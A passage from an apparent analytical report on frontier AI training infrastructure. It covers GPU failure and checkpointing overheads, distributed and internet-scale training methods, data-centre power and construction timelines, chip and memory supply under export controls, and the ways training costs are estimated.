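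Individual chips are hardly more reliable than they were two years earlier. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), by a different Meta team, puts the time between failures on 100,000 GPUs at 18 minutes, or about one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, so the rate varies between systems.

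The basic protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the other values that training needs in order to resume. After a failure, the job goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work since then. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. If saving takes *c* seconds, the job saves every *t* seconds, and failures come every *M* seconds on average, then

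share of time lost = c/t + t/(2M)

The share of training time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work after failures is smallest when the interval between checkpoints is t = √(2cM), where c is the time each save takes and M is the average time between failures. The loss is then √(2c/M). Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applies the formula to Llama 3.1, where saving took about 2.5 seconds. The best interval was four minutes, and the loss was about 2.1%.

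Saving a model to the memory of other GPUs is faster than saving it to storage. Epoch AI estimates that saving four copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 this way takes 0.32 seconds. The table uses both saving times and Meta's rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours.

| GPUs | Time between interruptions | Interruptions in 100 days | Loss with 2.5-second saves | Loss with 0.32-second saves |
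|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 15 days | 7 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 840 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 5,100 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes | 51,000 | 17% | 6% |

Copies in memory can slow training, though. In *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026), the overhead ranged from 3.7% to 176% depending on how the run was divided. The test used only eight older GPUs, so its figures are a poor guide to the overhead at Meta's scale, but a developer can't assume a method tuned for one system will suit another.

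Epoch AI concluded that failures won't limit the size of training runs. It calculated that checkpointing to storage becomes unworkable only at around 70 million GPUs, and checkpointing to memory at around 560 million. The calculation compares the time between failures with the time it takes to save a checkpoint, but leaves out the time it takes to restart the job, which Meta found was the bigger problem.

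Salpekar and colleagues report that an ordinary restart on 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, even after much work to shorten it. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. A million-GPU job with ten-minute restarts and an interruption every three minutes would hardly ever train.

Some of the delay comes from finding a replacement. Returning the job's GPUs to the company's general pool and requesting new ones can take five minutes, so Meta keeps spare GPUs ready. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster losing 20 servers an hour, each taking a day to replace, needs 480 spare servers, under half a percent of the total. Even with spares, the GPUs have to reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can then take several minutes, compared with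 20 seconds for a normal one.

Meta's solution was to restart only the replica that contains the fault. This is impossible in ordinary data parallelism, where the gradient is a sum over all replicas and losing any one of them interrupts training (*SPARe*, 2026). Salpekar and colleagues changed the gradient exchange so that replicas can leave and rejoin. When a GPU fails, its replica of several thousand GPUs goes offline and the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. Once repaired, the replica copies the current parameters from healthy GPUs while they work on the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, receives the others' total, and applies the same update as they do, which brings it up to date.

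This cut the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three on 98,000 GPUs and raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. The changing batch size might have harmed the model, but tests on 256 GPUs found no significant effect on its final quality. Applying that result to a full-size run is an extrapolation.

Networks fail as well, but Araujo and colleagues found that they could largely ignore broken links between switches. MRC stops using a bad path within tens of microseconds and resends the missing data by another route.

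Faults that corrupt numbers without stopping a chip are harder to deal with. In a job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. Meta wrote its own software to find faulty servers by running identical calculations and comparing the results.

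### What Prometheus achieved

Goodput is the share of a cluster's time that goes into useful progress. Lee and colleagues report goodput of more than 85% for pretraining Muse Wonder and more than 90% for its reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably has higher goodput because many of the GPUs generate rollouts independently, so one fault stops fewer of them.

Smaller runs lose less time to interruptions. Epoch AI's 2.1% figure for Llama 3.1 excludes restarts. Adding the roughly five minutes that Epoch estimates for recovering from each failure brings the loss to about 5%, or a goodput of 95%. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% for their 32,000-GPU job. Prometheus's goodput of 85% is somewhat lower, but far above the 44% that ordinary restarts would have allowed at 100,000 GPUs. If the pretraining run used that many GPUs, each interruption lost at most about four minutes.

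The million-chip run described earlier would take 100 days and cost $4.8 billion in rent if nothing failed. It would take 118 days and cost $5.6 billion with 85% goodput, or 227 days and $10.9 billion with 44%. Raising goodput from 44% to 85% would therefore save $5.3 billion, so a developer could spend billions on engineers and still save money, if hiring engineers were enough to achieve that improvement.

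Much of the knowledge is now public, since Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have described their methods in detail, but a follower still needs practice on its own machines. Many of the faults appear only at scale, and experiments at that scale are so expensive that Salpekar and colleagues could not repeat their restart measurements to average out the noise. A follower with 128 GPUs doesn't need this knowledge or practice, but one moving from 10,000 GPUs to 100,000 should expect its first large run to go worse than the leader's latest one. Its effective gap in compute is therefore larger than the difference in chip counts.

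### Training across several sites

Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that few single sites can supply enough power and cooling for the largest clusters, which is pushing developers to spread them over several sites. The Prometheus cluster is already spread over several buildings, and Lee and colleagues say it will grow to about a million GPUs working in lockstep.

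Distance rules out some ways of dividing the work. In Meta's network, Salpekar and colleagues measured delays 30 times longer between buildings than within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each replica of the model inside one building. It sends only the gradients between buildings, once per step, so the few extra milliseconds hardly matter when a step lasts 20 seconds.

The volume of data is the harder part. Meta (2026) connects the sites through a network layer it calls backend aggregation. Techstrong.it reports a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to send data at once over 800-gigabit connections. Meta also plans to link regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

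A group with only ordinary internet connections does not have links of this kind. A model with 107 billion parameters has a gradient of about 214 gigabytes, which takes nearly half an hour to send at one gigabit per second. At that speed, exchanging gradients after every step would leave the chips idle almost all the time.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids most of this traffic by synchronising rarely:

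1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone on its own text for many steps, often hundreds.
3. The sites send one another the total change in their parameters over that period.
4. They average the changes, apply the result to the shared model, and start again from there.

Synchronising every 100 steps cuts the traffic a hundredfold, and compressing the changes cuts it further. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them can produce a worse model than constant synchronisation would. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model over a one-gigabit network in this general way. Google's researchers have continued the work, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that is also meant to withstand failures.

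The largest training run over the public internet produced *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. The run used SparseLoCo, which heavily compresses the changes to the model that machines send each other. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, reports a 72-billion-parameter run on a trillion tokens. That run took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times as much as INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in 2024.

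*Covenant-72B* reports results competitive with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. The comparison is loose because the models were trained on different text, but it suggests that slow connections need not make a model of this size perform badly.

It is still a small run by current standards. It used 1.4 times as much compute as GPT-3 and less than a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. A sevenfold increase between 2024 and early 2026 works out to roughly fourfold a year, about the same as growth at the frontier or a little slower, so internet training has not been closing the gap. (Two runs are not much of a trend.)

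Synchronising clusters only rarely reduces the need for a single large site and an expensive network, but training still takes as many chips. Matching the 250,000 H100-equivalents used to train GPT-6 Astra would take about 2,000 clusters of 128 H100s, all training one model for months. In DiLoCo, each cluster must also hold the whole model in memory, which limits a cluster of 128 H100s to about 640 billion parameters.

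A volunteer network could therefore repeat GPT-3, and has done more than that, but is still far from matching the frontier. The method is more useful to a company or government that already owns several medium-sized sites, each large enough to hold the model, but can't get enough power to build a single large site.

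## Power, chips and construction time

A developer that trains a model at one site needs all the electricity for it delivered there. A million H100s would need more power than a large nuclear reactor supplies, and a grid connection of that size can take longer to arrange than the buildings take to build. The chips are also scarce, because they depend on a few factories whose output the largest buyers book in advance.

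### From the chip to the whole site

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The multiplier of 2.44 that Epoch AI uses to get from chip power to facility power is the product of three factors:

| Level | Factor | One H100 | A million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | | 700 W | 0.70 GW |
| Server, with processors, storage and internal links | 1.53 | 1,070 W | 1.07 GW |
| All computing equipment ("IT power") | 1.14 | 1,220 W | 1.22 GW |
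| Whole facility, with cooling and electrical losses | 1.4 | 1,710 W | 1.71 GW |

A large reactor produces about 1 GW. The last factor varies between operators. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which would lower the estimate for a million H100s to 1.47 GW, close to the 1.4 GW assumed for the million-chip run.

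Newer chips do more computation per watt. The first cluster at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has about 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, which draw 210 MW with their servers, according to a company filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra needed about 300 MW for the whole facility, less than a third of a reactor's output. H100s with the same total computing capacity would have needed over 400 MW. Nvidia claims that its next generation, Rubin, performs 5.4 times as much computation per megawatt as Blackwell. Even if the real gain is smaller, a follower that waits can get much more compute from the same grid connection.

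### A small bill and a long wait

Running 1.4 GW for 100 days takes about 3.4 terawatt-hours. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $200 million, or about 4% of the $4.8 billion rent for the million-chip run. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* uses the average US industrial price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the bill to $300 million, still only 6% of the rent.

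Waiting for power costs far more than buying it. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. At a 1.4 GW site, a developer would forgo $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion for each month of delay, about six times the electricity bill for the whole run. Developers will therefore pay a high price to get power early. Power matters much more as a limit on where and when they can build a cluster than as an addition to its cost.

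Power demand limits which countries can host many large AI clusters. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that US AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but about 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's. A smaller country could still power one or two gigawatt-scale sites. Within the United States, developers favour places such as Texas, where natural gas is plentiful and permits are easier to get. They can build far from cities because generating an answer takes much longer than sending it over the network.

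### How gigawatt sites get their power

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the IT power of the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. With cooling and losses included, each probably needs more than 1 GW at full load. Their ranking is uncertain because about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be the largest when it reaches about 2,263 MW in 2028.

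Natural gas meets much of this new demand. It is fairly cheap, and gas plants can run day and night and be built faster than most alternatives. Abilene uses on-site gas turbines and grid power, some of it from local wind farms, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A 2 GW Stargate site in nearby Shackelford County, due in late 2028, will have its own gas-fired grid.

Diesel generators usually provide only backup power. US air-pollution rules impose major permitting requirements on any site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that limit within hours. Some developers can also get power sooner by agreeing to use less when the grid is under strain, perhaps 1% to 5% of the time.

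Nuclear power will arrive later. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, planned to restart it in 2028 and later hoped to do so in 2027. Google signed a similar contract in October 2025 for the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, due back in early 2029. Both reactors already exist, and new ones will take longer. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, recently received the first US construction permit for a small modular reactor but has not decided whether to build it (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). Each reactor of this design would produce about 300 MW, so Colossus 2 would need five.

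### Memphis: turbines first, grid later

A developer can save a lot of time by generating its own power. When xAI planned Colossus 1, its first large site in Memphis, utilities indicated that supplying power would take years. The company brought in mobile gas generators instead and had its first cluster running in about four months, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

It repeated the approach on a larger scale at Colossus 2. It began clearing land in February 2025, next to a warehouse-sized building that already stood there. Epoch AI traced the growth from satellite images and company filings:

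| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

(The June figure for computing capacity is lower than the 1.5 million in Epoch AI's November summary, although the November power ranking still has the site at 946 MW.)

The electricity came from a former power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators let trailer-mounted turbines run there for up to a year without an air permit. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in satellite images from May 2026, and by July the regulators had counted 69, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW. Gaffney reported that this made the site one of the largest power plants in Mississippi and that residents could hear it inside their homes.

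Building so quickly exposed xAI to legal risk. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April, arguing that the company was running a power plant without a permit, and then asked the court to shut down the turbines. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The US Department of Justice supported xAI, citing national security. In August, the company agreed to remove the 69 temporary turbines, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026).

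A permanent plant of 41 turbines is meant to take over much of the load. Mississippi approved about 1.2 GW for it in March 2026 and later upheld the permit after a challenge. None of the turbines had been installed in May, but the company was building the plant by September, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026).

The plant will not be enough by itself. With Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses, Colossus 2 already needs about 1.3 GW at full load and would need 2.1 GW after the expansion planned for early 2027.

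The rest may come from the grid. On 29 November 2026, Musk announced a 500-kilovolt connection to the TVA that would provide "almost a gigawatt", according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Only Musk has given that figure. If it is right, the connection and the permanent plant would together just cover the expanded site. The TVA's board approved a load of "more than 100 megawatts" in August but published no upper limit. The TVA has since welcomed the connection publicly, and Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that power was flowing.

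Batteries help steady the power supply. GPUs in a training run pause and resume together, so the site's demand can swing sharply within seconds. A satellite image from July showed 720 container-sized Tesla Megapack batteries at the Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery*. If each delivers about a megawatt, as Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1 suggest, they could briefly supply about 0.7 GW.

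### How long a site takes

The usual estimate of two years to reach a gigawatt is only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction, but the low end was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. By the figures above, the site passed 1 GW of facility power between April and June 2026, after 13 to 16 months. That is still very fast, although xAI had the advantage of an existing building.

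These dates are approximate. Epoch AI infers them from permits and satellite images, and a site may already be well past a gigawatt when new evidence appears. Without better information, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, if power and cooling are in place.

Grid connections often take longer than construction. Cleanview reports waits of more than five years in Virginia and the rest of PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Developers can shorten the wait by paying for the equipment themselves. SpaceXAI is responsible for building the lines and transformers for its connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for a planned site in Arizona.

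But buyers also have to wait for the equipment. By 2025, large transformers commonly took two years or more to arrive, and makers of the biggest gas turbines had sold most of their output for the next several years. Smaller mobile turbines are quicker to get, but a few customers can take much of the supply. SpaceXAI's commitments make up 67% of the order book of Solaris, which rents out turbines. SpaceX also agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, roughly ten times the electricity bill for the million-chip run.

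The longer a follower takes to open a site, the further the frontier moves in the meantime. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 8.5-fold in 16 months and about 330-fold in 3.6 years. Even at 2.5-fold a year, it increases 27-fold in 3.6 years. A follower can avoid much of the wait by renting, as Anthropic did when it gained access to Colossus 2 in 2026, but only if somebody else has already built a site and is willing to share it.

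### Memory and packaging

A site with enough power still needs chips. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. A process called advanced packaging joins the two with thousands of tiny wires.

Few companies can make these parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic dies and packages them with HBM, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. A shortage of any one part limits the number of finished chips.

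The supply of memory and packaging for AI chips is harder to expand than the supply of logic. Epoch AI found that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They can get more logic dies by outbidding makers of phones and laptops. But they already take nearly all the HBM and packaging, so making many more AI chips requires new factories.

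Memory is also the largest expense among chip components. Its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI. Buyers have responded by ordering far ahead. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026. A newcomer designing its own chips must compete for this capacity with companies that can commit billions of dollars years in advance, and one buying finished chips must compete with the chipmakers' largest customers.

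Chips and the power to run them also have to be available at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, those chips would need about 20 GW of IT power, though the Rubin chips among them should lower that figure.

### What export controls change

For Chinese developers, chips are a tighter limit than power. US export controls keep them from buying Nvidia's most powerful chips and keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the machines that print the smallest transistors. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, therefore produces fewer and weaker chips.

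Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and less than the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 data center.

Large chips are difficult to manufacture with the equipment available in China. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can make a good phone processor with its newest process, but TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) expects low yields for the much larger dies in AI chips. If defects occur at random, the share of defect-free dies falls exponentially with die area. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would have no defects, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies.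 Huawei reduced its die size by roughly this much between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

HBM is the main bottleneck for now. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory and 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Another 80,000 use more recently smuggled memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM.

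China's production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as China makes in 2028, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei does. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would then produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to about 11%.

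Cheap electricity does not make up for the lower efficiency of Huawei's chips. ChinaTalk compared two 400 MW data centres, one using Nvidia's Blackwell racks and the other using Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which each join 384 chips. That much power could run 2,154 Nvidia racks or 520 Huawei systems, and the Nvidia data centre would do nearly twice as much useful computation in training. The Huawei data centre, in China, would save about $250 million on electricity over three years, but either one would need more than $4 billion of hardware.

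The result depends on which chips the controls allow. ChinaTalk made its calculation after the Trump administration decided to permit sales of the H200, an improved H100. A Chinese site full of H200s would reach about 90% of the American site's useful performance, but short supply and strict licences could limit how many are sold. Chinese developers can also rent computing capacity abroad.

The controls have not stopped large training runs on Chinese chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on roughly 50,000 domestic chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (2026), the model outscored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a demanding coding test.

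Meituan had started adapting its software in July 2023, and the first complete training run succeeded in early 2024. The engineers had to solve problems that developers using Nvidia's mature software rarely face. On the first 10,000-chip cluster, the job failed before training began because the scheduling software couldn't store a number as large as the job's memory requirement. One important calculation initially ran 20 to 70 times slower than the standard version.

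Observers believe the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C. If so, the cluster was equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI used for Astra. The controls therefore limit the size of Chinese training runs, and the number of experiments developers can do alongside them, more than they limit developers' ability to train a good model.

### What is known about Z.ai's gigawatt site

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had completed a 1 GW data centre that uses only domestic chips and had started operating part of it. The report relied on one anonymous source, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*. The source described several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but the report did not name the chips. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026)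 called the site one of the largest built by a Chinese model developer.

The site's gigawatt of capacity is a poor guide to how much computation it performs. Five clusters of 10,000 Huawei chips, for example, would draw about 80 MW, less than a tenth of that capacity, and would provide about as much computing power as 40,000 H100s.

Filling the whole site would take around 500,000 such chips, based on ChinaTalk's power figures. That is a third of Huawei's estimated production for 2026, and other Chinese companies want those chips too. The full site would then have the computing power of about 390,000 H100s, less than half of what Colossus 2 gets from each gigawatt.

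These figures are only illustrative, since the chips may not be Huawei's. There is also no public information on their utilisation or on which models Z.ai has trained there. The report is good evidence that a Chinese developer can secure a gigawatt of power, but weak evidence that it can obtain enough chips to fill a site of that size.

### Did power stop scaling after GPT-5?

In 2024, some forecasters argued that growth in training runs would slow sharply after GPT-5. The largest data centres then drew around 150 MW. The forecasters expected GPT-5 to need about 250 MW, and a run with ten times as many GPUs to need 1 to 2.5 GW. No data centre that large existed, and they thought one might take four years to build.

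Predictions that power would become a serious constraint were right, but they were wrong about how long it would hold developers back. GPT-5 needed less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, so it did not mark the expected limit. Developers also built gigawatt sites faster than predicted, partly by generating their own electricity. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to 1.1 million in mid-2026.

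It is unclear whether any single training run has used a gigawatt. If Astra's run used little more than 100,000 GPUs, it needed about 300 MW, close to what the forecasters had expected for GPT-5. Sites that could power a much larger run exist, but no developer has disclosed such a run.

Growth at the largest sites may also be slowing. If the record for computing capacity at a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The 3.7 million planned for Meta's Hyperion would mean a doubling about every ten months. Faster construction could still close the gap. SpaceX aims to have about 13 GW in 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports identifying sites for more than 9 GW of that, including 3.6 GW under construction in November 2026.

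## What a frontier model costs to develop

Published costs for the same model can differ twentyfold without anyone having made a mistake, because people count different things. Four figures are in common use:

| Figure | How to calculate it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the final run | GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour | The price of repeating a known recipe on somebody else's chips |
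| Wear and energy for the final run | Value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity | The cost of the same run to a developer that owns its cluster |
| Research compute | All compute spending on experiments, data generation, failed runs and final runs | The cost of finding the recipe and then using it |
| Capital cost of the site | Servers, network, buildings and power equipment at purchase price | The money somebody has to raise before training can start |

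They overlap, so adding them up would count the same chips more than once.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In its technical report, the company said training had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, but many commentators treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the billions that American companies were putting into data centres.

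The figure is believable for what it covers. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do this in the reported GPU-hours, the H800s would have to average 33% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is an ordinary utilisation.

The rental cost of DeepSeek's training run is also roughly what another developer would have paid to repeat it on rented chips using DeepSeek's recipe. But that cost excludes the work that produced the recipe. DeepSeek also trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $70 million at the H100's release price, before servers and networking.

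### What a run uses up

A developer that owns its cluster pays no rent, but its hardware loses value as newer chips come out. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated this loss for 45 models released before 2024, each among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, the pace at which newer chips improve on it. In simplified form, their method is

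cost of the run ≈ purchase price × e^(−0.32a) × 0.32 × T

where *a* is the age of the hardware in years when training starts, counted from its release, and *T* is the length of the run in years. Electricity comes on top.

Cottier and colleagues put the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million. If those chips had been on sale for two years when training began, they were worth about $420 million at that point. A 95-day training run would use up 8% of that value, or $35 million. Their own figure for the run, which includes electricity, is $40 million, a twentieth of the purchase price.

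Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the runs at public cloud prices, which gave figures about twice as high on average. They expected these figures to be too high, because large developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private rates. Any single estimate for a model trained on GPUs could be wrong by a factor of three or four, but the growth rate is more certain. The cost of hardware wear and energy grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1, and the cost at cloud prices grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues calculated that at this pace the largest run would pass $1 billion in 2027.

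"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Computing hardware accounted for 47% to 65% of the cost, researchers and engineers for 29% to 49% (including their shares in the company), and energy for 2% to 6%.

### The experiments behind the run

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. More recent evidence points to a larger multiple. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used an earlier Epoch AI estimate of OpenAI's spending. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, had disclosed theirs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

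| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The two Chinese totals come from company documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took each model's training FLOP, mostly from Epoch AI's database, worked out how many GPU-hours that would take, and multiplied by a rental price.

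They matched each period's spending with the models that the company released one quarter later, since developers pay for research months before a release. For pretraining they assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35%, and for rent $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The cheapest and dearest combinations of these assumptions differ almost fivefold, so the error bars on all three shares are wide. (For reinforcement learning, they give a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which could change the cost of that stage considerably.)

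MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

Even allowing for these errors, each company spent far more on finding out what to train than on the final training runs. The shares imply that total research compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs. This multiple differs from Cottier and colleagues' partly because Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research compute, including basic research and models it never released. If DeepSeek's final run took a similar share, its research compute for V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars, because experiments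 tend to leave chips idle more often.

The split of research compute between experiments and final training runs matters for catching up because a follower may not have to repeat the leaders' experiments. It can read what leaders publish, pick up rumours, study how their models behave or train on those models' outputs. If a follower can skip many experiments this way, it should use a larger share of its research compute on final runs than a leader does.

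MiniMax fits this prediction, though its lead over OpenAI largely disappears if Hailuo is excluded. Z.ai does not fit. Its disclosed total leaves out hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%, which makes the fit worse. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide error bars, so it can't settle the question.

The share would be a weak test even with better data. A follower that needs half as many experiments for its language model might spend the savings on experiments for a video model, and its share would not change. Total spending is a more direct measure. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, but it was working at the frontier, so these totals don't show how much the followers saved by copying.

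### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate assumes Blackwell racks, grid power and a large American cloud company as owner. A site with its own gas turbines would probably cost more.

To combine the two amounts, Epoch AI converts the purchase price into equal yearly payments that cover both wear and the return investors expect. For an asset that lasts *n* years and a yearly return *r*, the payment is the purchase price multiplied by

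r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

For example, a 6% return over five years gives an annual cost factor of 0.24, which Epoch AI uses for servers and networks. Buildings last longer, so their factor is 0.13. The whole site then costs about $8.5 billion a year. Servers make up 60% of that, and electricity costs about $0.6 billion on Epoch AI's assumptions.

The site costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, and about $7 billion a year if it lasts seven. When chips become too old for frontier training, a company with many users can switch them to answering requests, but a follower with few users may have little else to do with them.

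The four figures for GPT-6 Astra range from about $0.4 billion to about $25 billion, assuming again that its run lasted 100 days. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, the rent would be $1.2 billion. Judging by Colossus 2, the 100,000 GPUs need about 190 MW of IT power. Building that much capacity would cost about $7 billion, and 100 days' worth of its yearly cost is about $0.4 billion. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half goes to research and development, as in 2025, that would be about $25 billion for all of the year's models and experiments.

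Extending Cottier and colleagues' cost trend from GPT-4 to September 2026 gives about $0.9 billion for hardware wear and energy. That is about twice the $0.4 billion estimate for Astra, but the difference is small given that the estimate relies on a guess about the length of Astra's training run.

### Renting by the hour or for a decade

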